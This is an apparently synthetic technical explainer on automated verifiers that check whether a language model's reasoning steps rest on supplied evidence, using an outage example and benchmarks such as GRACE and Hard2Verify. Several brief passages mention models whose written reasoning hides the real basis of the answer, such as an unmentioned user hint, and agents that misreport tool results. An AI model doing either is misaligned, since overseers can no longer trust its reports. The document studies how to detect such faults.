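# Automated checks of whether a language model's reasoning rests on its evidence, and what they miss

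## What it means for a reasoning trace to rest on its evidence

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Many models now write out steps of reasoning before or alongside their answer, and this text is called a *reasoning trace*. Researchers found in 2022 that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained models to write out their reasoning without being asked, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

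A reasoning trace often doesn't justify its answer, even when the answer is correct. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to check solutions written by language models. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Anyone relying on the reasoning therefore has to check the steps, and models write far too many for people to check by hand.

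A *step* is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence or a single claim. The *evidence set* is whatever documents, facts or tool results (such as the output of a search or database query) the model received or gathered for the question. A *verifier* is any program or model that scores a trace or its steps. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier as a function that takes a question, a chain of steps and some evidence, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

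Even dividing a trace into steps takes some judgement. Zheng and colleagues found the models' own paragraph breaks so erratic that they had another model insert new ones, and they discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. Outside verifiers also cannot check the raw traces of reasoning models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because the companies do not publish them. They can score only the versions the companies choose to show.

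### A worked example

Suppose a company's servers went down and someone asks a model: did the software update cause the outage? The evidence set has four items.

- E1: update installed 10 March.
- E2: outage began 12 March at 09:00.
- E3: a server without the update failed at the same time.
- E4: voltage dropped at 08:59.

The model writes this trace:

1. The update went in on the 10th.
2. The outage came two days later.
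3. Such faults often take days to appear.
4. So the update caused the outage.

E1 supports step 1. Step 2 needs E1, E2 and a subtraction. Nothing in the evidence supports or contradicts step 3, though it may well be true of software in general. Step 4 rests only on step 3. The trace never uses E3 or E4, the two most important items. Together they show that one server never had the update, yet it failed at the same moment as the rest, one minute after the voltage dropped. That doesn't prove the power supply was at fault, but it makes the update an unlikely cause. A better answer would be that the evidence does not show that the update caused the failures.

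A reasoning trace can relate to its evidence in three ways. *Support* means that the evidence backs a step. *Contradiction* means that the evidence conflicts with a step, as E3 would if the model had written "every server that failed had the update". *Neglect* means that the trace never uses relevant evidence. Neglect is hard to attribute to any one step, because steps 1 and 2 contain no errors as written.

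Missing support is easy to confuse with contradiction. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes them in logical notation, where R is the reference text and c is a claim. R ⊭ c (the reference does not entail the claim) is strictly weaker than R ⊨ ¬c (the reference entails that the claim is false). Step 3 meets only the weaker condition, while the variant about every failed server meets both. A verifier that can only output "supported" or "not supported" would give both steps the same label.

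If the model skipped steps 3 and 4 and answered "yes" straight after step 2, every remaining step would still have support, a condition known as *local soundness*. But the trace would lack *global sufficiency*, which requires the trace as a whole to address the question and establish the submitted answer, because two dates can't establish a cause. A verifier that averages step scores would give this shortened trace a perfect score.

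### Four properties that come apart

A reasoning step is *grounded* if it follows from the evidence set, directly or through earlier grounded steps. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls much the same property context faithfulness. A step is *logically valid* if it follows from the premises it invokes, whatever their source, and *true* if what it states matches the world. A trace has *process faithfulness* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Reasoning can have one of these properties and lack another.

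| Holds | Fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Truth | Someone mistyped the date in E1, and step 1 repeats it |
| Grounding | Validity | "The update went in on the 10th, so the outage began on the 12th": E2 gives the date, but the "so" is empty |
| Validity | Grounding | "Every server that failed had the update; server 7 failed; so server 7 had the update" |
| Truth | Grounding | Step 3, if such faults do often take days to appear |
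| Process faithfulness | Grounding | The two-day gap really did lead the model to blame the update, and the trace gives that as the reason |
| Grounding | Process faithfulness | The model clears the update because the user hinted at a power fault, then writes a tidy argument from E3 and E4 |

Jacovi and colleagues had annotators judge the validity of the logic and the accuracy of the facts in two separate tasks. In one example, a trace gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the inference still counts as correct because annotators judging the logic had to take every stated fact as given.

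A reasoning step can be true even if the retrieved evidence doesn't support it. In the same work, Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs did not support. Nineteen were not factual. The other 21 were correct, and in 13 of those the paragraph was relevant but a reader needed further knowledge to connect it to the step, such as what the initials "ACM" stand for. The sample is small, but a grounding check used to detect falsehoods would have raised a false alarm on about half of these steps. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* warns of the same error in benchmark labels, where true additions count as hallucinations if the criterion is support from a reference.

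One remedy is to record both properties for every claim. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, records whether each claim could have come from the supplied brief and, separately, whether it is correct. Misreading the number of restaurants in the brief is a different fault from inventing a fact that isn't in it, and a model can be good at reading but bad at recall, or the reverse. How much a true but ungrounded step matters depends on the use. An engineer might welcome step 3 as background, but an auditor who has to trace every claim to a record could not accept it.

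Unlike the other three, process faithfulness can't be judged just by reading the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when that influence can bypass it. Researchers look for this bypass by, for example, planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it, a line of work that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews. Researchers disagree about how much traces reveal. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the sceptical papers of summer 2025 and attributes Apple's negative results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

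A grounding check needs only the text of the trace and the evidence, so it can be run without settling that dispute. However, even a perfect grounding score does not show why the model answered as it did. Grounding checks would still be useful if a trace were shown to be faithful to the model's process, because, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out, a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

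Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that "faithfulness" is used to mean both consistency with the query and earlier steps and an accurate account of the model's internal process. This makes the literature harder to follow, because a reported improvement in faithfulness could refer to either.

### How to score a verifier

To test a verifier, researchers have people label steps as sound or faulty and compare the verifier's verdicts with the labels. *Good-step acceptance* is the share of sound steps the verifier accepts, also known as the true positive rate or TPR. *Bad-step rejection* is the share of faulty steps it rejects, the true negative rate or TNR. Either is trivial to maximise alone, so a common summary is their harmonic mean, *balanced F1*:

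balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so the product in the numerator is zero and so is the score. A coin flip accepts half the sound steps and rejects half the faulty ones, so it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. More generally, a verifier that ignores the text and accepts each step with probability p scores 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5 and is 0.18 at p = 0.9.

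A verifier can have high plain accuracy even if it accepts every step without checking. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps from answers to recent olympiad-level problems, and 1,080 of the steps were correct. A verifier that accepted them all would be right 58% of the time. In the main dataset from Jacovi and colleagues, 1,063 of 1,250 logical steps are correct, so the same verifier would reach 85%.

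Real models behave like this. On the step-level task in *Hard2Verify*, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy (the plain average of TPR and TNR) of 54.28 out of 100 and a balanced F1 of 18.37. Together, these scores imply that one of the two rates was about 98% and the other about 10%. Pandit and colleagues report that weak verifiers mark nearly every step correct, so the model must have accepted almost all the sound steps and caught about one faulty step in ten. GPT-5 scored 85.83. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4 and the same prompt and got 85.3.

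Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Zheng and colleagues call their version of the harmonic mean "F1", a name that usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Jacovi and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the ordinary F1 scores for each class.

The papers also differ in how they treat steps that come after a mistake. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error. Jacovi and colleagues leave a step's logical correctness undefined if it follows an incorrect logical step. Pandit and colleagues mark everything derived from a mistake as wrong. A verifier that flagged step 3 of the outage trace but accepted step 4 would satisfy the earliest-error rule but lose marks under the strict one. The strict rule matches the definition of grounding, because a step can inherit support only from steps that have it.

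Human labels are also unreliable. Jacovi and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers moved 18% of the answers into a separate set because too few annotators agreed on at least one step. A difference of a few points between two verifiers on data like these may mean very little.

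### Early verifiers and what replaced them

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad attempt to score reasoning steps without a human-written model answer. Its grounding score turns each step and each source sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. For each step, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any source sentence and rescales it to (1 + cosine) / 2, then averages the results over all steps. Similarity does not reliably show support. For example, "every server that failed had the update" is close in wording to E3 but contradicts it. The suite therefore also includes an *entailment check*, also called natural language inference (NLI), which judges whether a premise text makes a second text true, makes it false, or settles neither.

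*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treats the trace as an informal proof. Each step's conclusion should follow from its premises, avoid contradicting anything earlier, and make the answer easier to predict. On each measure, a chain gets the score of its worst step. The paper compares methods on chains with inserted errors. When the error was a negated statement, its presence had a correlation of 0.40 with ROSCOE's embedding alignment scores, 0.82 with ROSCOE's entailment scores, and 0.88 with ReCEval's scores. On real model solutions to grade-school maths problems, ReCEval's correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.36, against 0.28 for earlier methods.

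REVEAL, the benchmark from Jacovi and colleagues, provides human labels that both projects lacked, marking factual support and logic separately for 3,360 model-written steps. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters did best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step, with a macro-F1 of 88.4 against 85.9 for the best prompted language model. It came last at deciding whether a step followed from earlier steps, with 47.3 against 77.6.

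Lee and Hockenmaier took that result as a sign that skill at one criterion does not carry over to another. Their survey sorts the field's criteria into four categories. Groundedness is agreement with the query, which includes any retrieved evidence. Validity is freedom from errors of inference. If the query gives Einstein's death as 1955, the step "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded. The same step is invalid if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. Coherence requires earlier steps to introduce what a step uses, so a trace that adds 42 to 16 without explaining the 42 is incoherent. Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Process faithfulness is not a separate category. In the published version, Lee and Hockenmaier renamed groundedness "factuality", which makes it easy to confuse with truth, the mistake that the outage example was meant to prevent.

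Two kinds of verifier now do much of the checking. A *process reward model* is trained to score each reasoning step, and developers use it to select traces or to train on them. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to rate a step or trace directly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews separate families of benchmarks for each. So far, the judges have been better at finding errors. Zheng and colleagues found that existing process reward models did worse than general models prompted to criticise, and in *Hard2Verify* the best process reward model reached a balanced F1 of 60.27, compared with 85.83 for GPT-5. Pandit and colleagues attribute the gap to training, because a process reward model typically learns to predict a step's utility, meaning whether it could lead to a correct final answer, and a wrong step can still do that. Both comparisons used mathematics,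 where a step's correctness depends on mathematical rules and there are no documents for it to contradict or neglect.

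## Checking one step against the evidence

To check a step, a verifier splits the reasoning trace into units, selects the evidence relevant to each unit, classifies how the two are related, and outputs a label, usually with a reason. Errors carry forward from one stage to the next, so even an excellent entailment check will give a wrong verdict if it receives half a claim or the wrong passage.

### Cutting the trace into claims

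A single sentence, the most obvious unit to check, can hold several claims. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to accept multi-part statements when the evidence backed only part of them. Many verifiers therefore split sentences into *atomic claims*, each stating one fact. *CREDENCE* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that gives the years of Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. The program splits the sentence at "and", so the second claim begins "He received" and doesn't identify who "he" is. A repair rule then replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name.

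The outage trace needs similar repairs. Nobody can check "the outage came two days later" without knowing what it came after, so the claim should read "the outage began two days after the update went in". Step 4 is harder to repair because "So the update caused the outage" contains two claims, that the update caused the outage and that this follows from step 3. A program that keeps only "the update caused the outage" drops the inference, which is the part that most needs checking.

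Splitting a claim can also cause problems. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating facts and restoring the context that gives them meaning. Its method searches for evidence on each piece separately, but scores that evidence against the full claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) argues that splitting helps only if each sub-claim has its own matching evidence and a reliable label, and can otherwise make verification worse.

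*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences with sentences instead of splitting them into atomic claims, partly because splitting introduces errors and partly because people read and write in sentences. For GRACE, Pham and colleagues told the models to write numbered steps with citations, so the reasoning was already split, but this requires control over the prompt.

### Choosing the evidence

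A verifier can compare every step with all the evidence when there are only four items, but when there are thousands of pages, a search program has to choose the passages. A bad choice can be worse than no evidence. *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) paired 646 correct answers to medical questions with near-identical copies that contained a factual error, typically one changed word. Language models scored 57–60% (macro-F1) at telling correct answers from altered ones with no passage to consult, and 68–91% with the right passage. With a deliberately wrong passage they scored about 35%, which is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

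Kwok and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the verifier abstain whenever the passage shared too few words with the question. On an equal mix of right and wrong passages, this raised the score from 61.0% to 74.2% on the cases the verifier still answered. However, the wrong passages were easy to filter out because they shared almost no words with the questions. A report on a different outage in the same month would share many words with the question about the update and would probably pass the filter.

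A verifier can also reject a correct citation because its passages are numbered differently from the ones the reasoning model saw. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) describes a system that answers multiple-choice questions about text and images. One model, the solver, writes a trace with numbered citations, and a second model, the verifier, checks them. The solver's prompt holds up to five passages per search query and ten in total. The verifier must rebuild that list using the same rules for filtering and shortening it. If the two lists differ by even one entry, a correct citation can point to a different passage in the verifier's list, and the verifier will report it as fabricated.

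Suppose the solver received E1 to E4 as items 1 to 4, but the verifier's filter dropped E1. In the verifier's list, item 1 is now the time of the outage, and there is no item 4. Step 1 cites item 1 for the installation date, but the verifier finds no such date there. Any step that cites item 4 for the voltage drop appears to have invented a source. Both citations were correct when the solver wrote them. In Rao and colleagues' system, such verdicts can also trigger a new search, with up to three attempts in all. Attaching permanent identifiers to the passages would be a simple way to avoid the problem.

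Some citation checks need no language model. *VERITYGATE* (2026) tests whether each cited identifier exists in the supplied records and whether each number matches one in the records character for character. In 150 descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from structured records, it found 388 number errors and 6 citations of evidence that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no number errors and cited nonexistent evidence once. Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would reject "two days" in step 2 because that phrase appears in neither E1 nor E2. It would also accept a number copied correctly from the records but attached to the wrong thing.

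### Classifying the relation

Most step scorers are either entailment models or LLM judges. An entailment model, which is usually small, takes one premise and one claim and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. An LLM judge is prompted with the evidence, the question and often the whole trace, and writes its verdict as text.

Chu and colleagues treat classification as filling in a grid. For each response sentence r and evidence sentence s, a function φ(r, s) gives +1 if s supports r, −1 if s contradicts r, and 0 if s is irrelevant. For the outage trace, the grid might look like this:

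| | E1: update, 10 March | E2: outage, 12 March | E3: server without update failed | E4: voltage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: update went in on the 10th | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2: outage two days later | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3: such faults take days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4: update caused the outage | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A checker that tests a step against one piece of evidence at a time might find no support for step 2, even though the step is clearly correct. Neither E1 nor E2 entails on its own that the outage came two days after the update.

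The −1 for step 4 depends on how strict the standard is. E3 makes it unlikely that the update brought down the other servers but doesn't logically rule it out, so a strict entailment check would output 0. Chu and colleagues use a more lenient standard. In one of their examples, a trial in which patients on a drug survived no longer than those on a placebo contradicts the claim that the drug reduces mortality.

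To measure how much wider context helps, Chu and colleagues trained two versions of the same 395-million-parameter model. One received a single pair of sentences at a time, and the other received the full response and all the evidence. The full-context version was much better at finding contradictions (an F1 of 89.2 against 70.0) but only slightly better at finding support (75.6 against 72.3). Qwen3-235B, a general model about 600 times larger, scored 85.6 on contradictions and 78.1 on support when its prompt included seven examples.

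Most of the contradictions in that test were artificial. Annotators had found only 94 contradicting pairs in the original material and 4,565 supporting ones, so Chu and colleagues wrote paragraphs that added another 3,246 contradicting pairs and placed them in the evidence as new documents. When they shuffled the evidence sentences, the full-context model's contradiction score fell to 70.4, about the same as the pairwise model's. They conclude that the full-context model uses relations between sentences, but it might also have learned to recognise the inserted documents as blocks. There is some evidence against this, because it found 18 of the 24 natural contradictions in the test set and the pairwise model found one, but 24 is a small sample.

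### Why "contradicted" and "unsupported" need separate labels

A verifier that outputs only "supported" or "not supported" leaves its user unsure what to do next. It would label both step 3 and the claim that every failed server had the update "not supported", although the first needs a source and the second needs a correction.

The problem is worse when the sources disagree. Suppose a second log gave the installation date as 11 March. That log would contradict step 1, but a verifier that searched only for support would find the first log and accept the step without warning.

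Chu and colleagues tested whether people make this mistake too. Thirty participants read responses alongside their sources and decided whether to cite each sentence as written. The right decision was not to cite sentences that had both supporting and contradicting evidence. Participants got this right 27.9% of the time with no highlighting and 23.4% when the display highlighted only supporting passages. With contradicting passages highlighted as well, they got it right 51.9% of the time, still missing almost half of the conflicts. The gap between the first two figures could be chance, but the improvement from showing contradictions is large. Human annotators made the highlights, so the experiment measures how much highlighting contradictions helps when the highlights are correct. A real verifier would get some wrong.

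### The label and the reason

A verifier's verdict is easier to check when the verifier explains it. For each problem it finds, the verifier in Rao and colleagues' system quotes the claim, labels it as a fake citation, a claim not in the evidence, misrepresented evidence or a fabrication, and writes what the evidence contains. It then gives an overall verdict and a confidence level. For step 3, it might quote "such faults often take days to appear", label the claim as not in the evidence, and write that no item describes how long faults take.

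A verdict can be unreliable even when its format is clear. On 1,000 science questions, the system's 32-billion-parameter verifier made the correct accept-or-reject decision 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. A smaller model was correct 9.9% of the time. Rao and colleagues derived the correct decisions from answer accuracy and automatic entailment scores, so some of the disagreement may reflect errors in those reference decisions. Still, the smaller model's written feedback was useless for guiding a new search.

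### GRACE: a benchmark for steps with supplied evidence

GRACE tests the whole judgement on reasoning traces from models that were given the evidence. Ten models, eight with open weights plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to link facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor contains logic questions from graduate admissions tests, and LogiQA contains logic questions from Chinese civil service exams. Pham and colleagues removed the logic questions that required facts from outside the passage, about two-thirds of ReClor and half of LogiQA. The models produced about 160,000 traces.

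Pham and colleagues derived the error categories from the traces. They had a language model write free-form descriptions of errors, grouped more than 30,000 of these descriptions by similarity, and merged the resulting 138 groups by hand into eight categories. Four categories cover faulty inference and apply to the two logic datasets, while the other four cover mishandled facts and apply to the two Wikipedia datasets.

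| Track | Category | Example from GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Reversed reasoning | The passage requires a group to be united to influence legislation; the step makes the inability to unite a requirement |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | The passage describes an alliance against Napoleon; the step makes him a member |
| Inference | Rule violation | The passage rules out Canada for Berto; the step sends him there |
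| Inference | Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise dilemmas; the step turns this into "every" |
| Grounding | Groundedness violation | No reference gives the place where a film director died; the step guesses Rome |
| Grounding | Contradiction | The passage states that the French won at Borodino; the step names the Russians |
| Grounding | Confusion | The passage gives the Dutch and Finnish terms for a type of college; the step uses the Dutch term for both countries |
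| Grounding | Evidence neglect | The passage dates the Circus Maximus; the step claims that the references do not |

The last category is narrower than neglect as defined earlier. It mainly covers a step that states information is missing when it is present. The outage trace leaves out E3 and E4 without stating that they are missing, so none of its steps would receive that label. Step 3 would be a groundedness violation. Step 4 could be a groundedness violation or an overreaching claim, depending on the track, because a verifier receives only the four categories for its track.

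Three LLM judges then labelled every step, and all three agreed on whether the step was sound in 79.2% of cases. Pham and colleagues drew a training set from the traces with high agreement. For the test set, they had people label the 2,044 steps in 437 traces on which the judges disagreed. Two annotators labelled each step independently, and another person settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful to the evidence and 0.75 for the type of error.

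The verifiers received the evidence, the question, the whole trace and the list of error types, and had to write an explanation before each label. The table shows how well selected models detected faulty steps (step F1) and identified the error type (category F1).

| Verifier | Step F1 | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
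| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |

Detecting an error is much easier than identifying its type. GPT-5.4 is only 3 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at detection but nearly 14 behind at identifying the type. A user deciding whether to correct a step or look for a source should therefore trust the error type less than the flag itself.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Without the list of error types, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. When asked only "is this step faithful?", a model evidently misses many errors that it can find when given the list. Judging one step at a time had no consistent effect. It cut Gemma's score to 67.3 but raised Qwen3.5-27B's to 75.6.

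Test traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer 49.5% of the time. Some of those steps were true statements from outside the evidence. In one trace, a model had to find the main airport for a footballer's club, and used its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. The answer is correct, but the step is unfaithful because no reference mentions this. In another trace, the model misread a rule about fraud in its first step and corrected itself in the second. Checking only final answers would miss both steps. The 49.5% includes such harmless additions and repaired errors, so it is not the share of faulty arguments that succeed by luck.

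These figures don't represent ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues chose test traces on which the judges disagreed. Such traces are harder to assess than typical ones, so a verifier would probably score higher on everyday material. The rate of unfaithful steps, from 29% on LogiQA to 49% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, is also specific to this selection. Two of the three judges, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B, were also tested as verifiers. Choosing cases on which they had disagreed with another judge may have lowered their scores relative to Gemini and GPT.

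However, the selection also removed traces on which all three judges made the same mistake, because these counted as agreed cases and could not enter the test set. GRACE therefore contains many borderline cases but few errors that fool every judge, and those are the errors a user would most want to know about.

### Scores on other benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact is a collection of eleven human-labelled datasets for testing whether a checker can tell if a document supports a claim. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 78.1 on this collection for a 1-billion-parameter verifier trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker seven times larger, scores 77.4, and GPT-4o scores 75.9. Without the written reasoning, the small verifier drops to 57.5. A checker that does well on one collection may still fail on another. On SciFact, a set of scientific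 claims, MiniCheck-7B scores 50.0, no better than guessing, while the 1-billion-parameter verifier scores 64.7.

Newer checkers lead LLM-AggreFact. *GauntletScore* (2026) lists the top five: Jev from Type-Safe, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity, d1-ultra from Liquid AI and Nimble from Bespoke Labs. It also cites research in which a small checker and a frontier model had statistically equal accuracy on 495 claims but made different errors. A buyer can't tell from an overall score whether a checker's errors are mostly bad claims accepted or good claims rejected.

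Verifiers do worse on the records of AI agents, which mix plans, tool calls and results. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into such records, for example by having the agent misreport what a tool returned. The best accuracy among 14 models was 72.4% in English (GPT-5.4) and 64.6% in Chinese (Gemini 3.1 Pro), while guessing would give about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% on a separate set of altered encyclopedia passages and factual answers, but that part of the benchmark supplies no evidence, so it tests what the model already knows rather than whether it can check a step against a document.

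### Small changes that reverse the meaning

One word can make a sound step false. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) builds test cases this way, such as by inserting "not" into a true claim about the football club Bayern Munich. The altered sentence keeps its topic and nearly all its wording, so similarity scores don't help detect the error.

In tests by Kwok and colleagues, a detector with access to evidence caught 58.8% of reversed negations (such as "with head injuries" changed to "without"), 76.5% of changed numbers and 82.4% of reversed directions (such as "higher" changed to "lower"). Their explanation is that a number either appears in the passage or doesn't, whereas a reversed negation leaves every content word in place. The rates are rough, because reversed directions make up only 3% of the 646 pairs. They may also be low, because the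 researchers kept only altered answers that had already fooled an LLM judge.

A standard entailment model, a small specialised checker that takes little compute to run, did poorly on the same single-word changes in medical text. Even with the correct passage, it scored 56.6% across all the edits, not far above guessing. The language model scored 91% with the correct passage, so the task is possible.

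Results on other material are much better. In *C2-Faith* (2026), o4-mini caught 93.1% of changed numbers and 94.9% of changed operators, such as "add" replaced by "subtract", in steps of mathematical reasoning. Edits that reworded more of the step were harder to catch, because the model could no longer compare it word for word with earlier steps. Chu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's F1 was 89.5 for contradictions that used a plain negation, an antonym or a replaced fact, but 61.5 for those that required several steps of inference.

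Kwok and colleagues found that the subtlety of an edit did not predict whether a verifier would catch it. Detection seems to depend more on whether something in the evidence directly conflicts with the altered words. If step 1 gave the date as the 11th, a checker could compare it with E1, but if step 2 gave the gap as three days, the checker would have to subtract one date from another. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a similar difference for an automatic detector of errors in financial text. On 50 samples that people had also checked, the detector missed 1.1% of overt fabrications but 46.6% of ungrounded magnitudes.

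Changes in how much a sentence claims are harder still to detect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested a verifier model on sentences edited to widen their scope or strengthen their wording. The model had to report whether the new version claimed more than the original. It detected 24.1% of 957 changes in scope and 8.8% of 794 changes in strength. In an earlier version of the test, the model rejected all 12 verified changes in strength, and each time its output noted the change but labelled it unimportant. In the outage trace, a change in strength would turn "the update may have caused the outage" into "the update caused the outage". An engineer could reasonably write the first version before looking at E3, but would stop investigating after concluding the second.

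Benchmark labels miss small errors too. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses in which annotators marked unsupported passages. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined 1,546 responses whose revised labels differed from the originals. The original annotators had marked no errors in 676 of them. The revision marked another 3,540 passages, of which 39% were unsupported generalisations, 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies, and 18% were inferences stated as fact. Under the original labels, a verifier that caught these errors would have scored worse than one that overlooked them.

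## Tracing support through the whole chain

A step can follow from an earlier step and still lack support from the evidence. In the outage trace, step 4 depends on step 3, which no evidence supports. A verifier that checks step 4 against the steps before it may well accept it.

Some verifiers behave this way by design. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a valid step as one that follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. If an earlier step is faulty, the verifier may output anything. Such verdicts can locate the first error in a trace, but they don't show which later steps depend on it. If step 3 were removed, step 4 would lose its support, but a later step that used only the two dates would still be supported.

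### Combining step scores

The simplest way to judge a whole trace is to score each step separately and combine the scores. Suppose a verifier gives the four outage steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.80. Step 4 scores high because the verifier treats step 3 as given.

| Rule | Trace score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.80 | Ignores step 3 |
| Average | 0.69 | Good steps partly hide a bad one |
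| Geometric mean | 0.51 | Corrects the product for length |
| Minimum | 0.10 | Equals the worst step |
| Product | 0.07 | Falls with nearly every added step |

*VersaPRM* (2025) uses the last-step, average and minimum rules, and *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that earlier work typically took the minimum. If the scores are independent probabilities, their product is the probability that every step is sound. The product heavily penalises long chains. Twenty steps scored at 0.95 have a product of 0.36, but a minimum of 0.95. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this penalty. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found it the best or nearly the best rule for choosing among eight candidate answers from models that handle images and text. But choosing among candidates requires only a good ranking, and an auditor could do little with a score of 0.51 for the outage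 trace.

None of these rules takes into account that step 4 depends on step 3. The minimum flags the outage trace only because step 3 itself scored badly.

### False alarms in long traces

If a trace fails whenever one of its steps fails, false alarms accumulate. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, will flag most sound 20-step traces:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

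In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread. In the Hard2Verify results from Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted 94.35% of sound steps, and responses averaged 9.3 steps. If its errors were independent, it would have accepted about 58% of fully sound responses, but it accepted 86%. Length is unlikely to explain the gap, because sound responses would have had to average fewer than three steps. The false alarms must have been concentrated in certain responses, many of which also contained real errors. The strict rule also made GPT-5 better at catching bad responses. It rejected 79% of faulty steps but 94% of faulty responses, because one flagged step is enough to reject a response.

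False alarms do more damage when a system rewrites every step its verifier flags. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a task of dependent steps that each succeed with probability p. At p = 0.95, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time. Checking and rewriting helps only if

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

Here c is the share of errors the verifier flags, r the share of those that the rewrite fixes, f the share of correct steps the verifier flags, and b the share of those that the rewrite breaks. Suppose c and r are both 0.8 and b is 0.5. If f is 5%, success over ten steps rises from 60% to 65%, but if f is 10%, it falls to 51%. The formula assumes independent steps, and the paper presents its prediction about long chains as an untested hypothesis.

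A second check on each alleged error can reduce false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two prompted roles. A proposer repeatedly divides a solution in two and looks for errors in the whole and in each part. A validator then judges, one at a time, whether each alleged error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest probability of being serious among the alleged errors, so one confirmed error can be enough to reject it.

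Nie and colleagues compared methods while allowing each to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b rejected 54.4% of invalid solutions as a plain judge, 69.2% when repeated judgements were put to a vote, and 84.7% with the two roles. On another set of competition problems, the plain judge could not reject any invalid solutions within the 5% limit, while voting rejected 38.4% and the two roles rejected 70.4%. A user would need some labelled solutions to choose a threshold that stays within such a limit.

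### Tracking premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) describes a method that records which earlier steps each step uses. A language model picks the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify a step, then checks the step's logic against that set alone. A program then follows these links through the trace and labels any valid step with a faulty premise an *accumulation error*. Step 4 of the outage trace would be an error of this kind.

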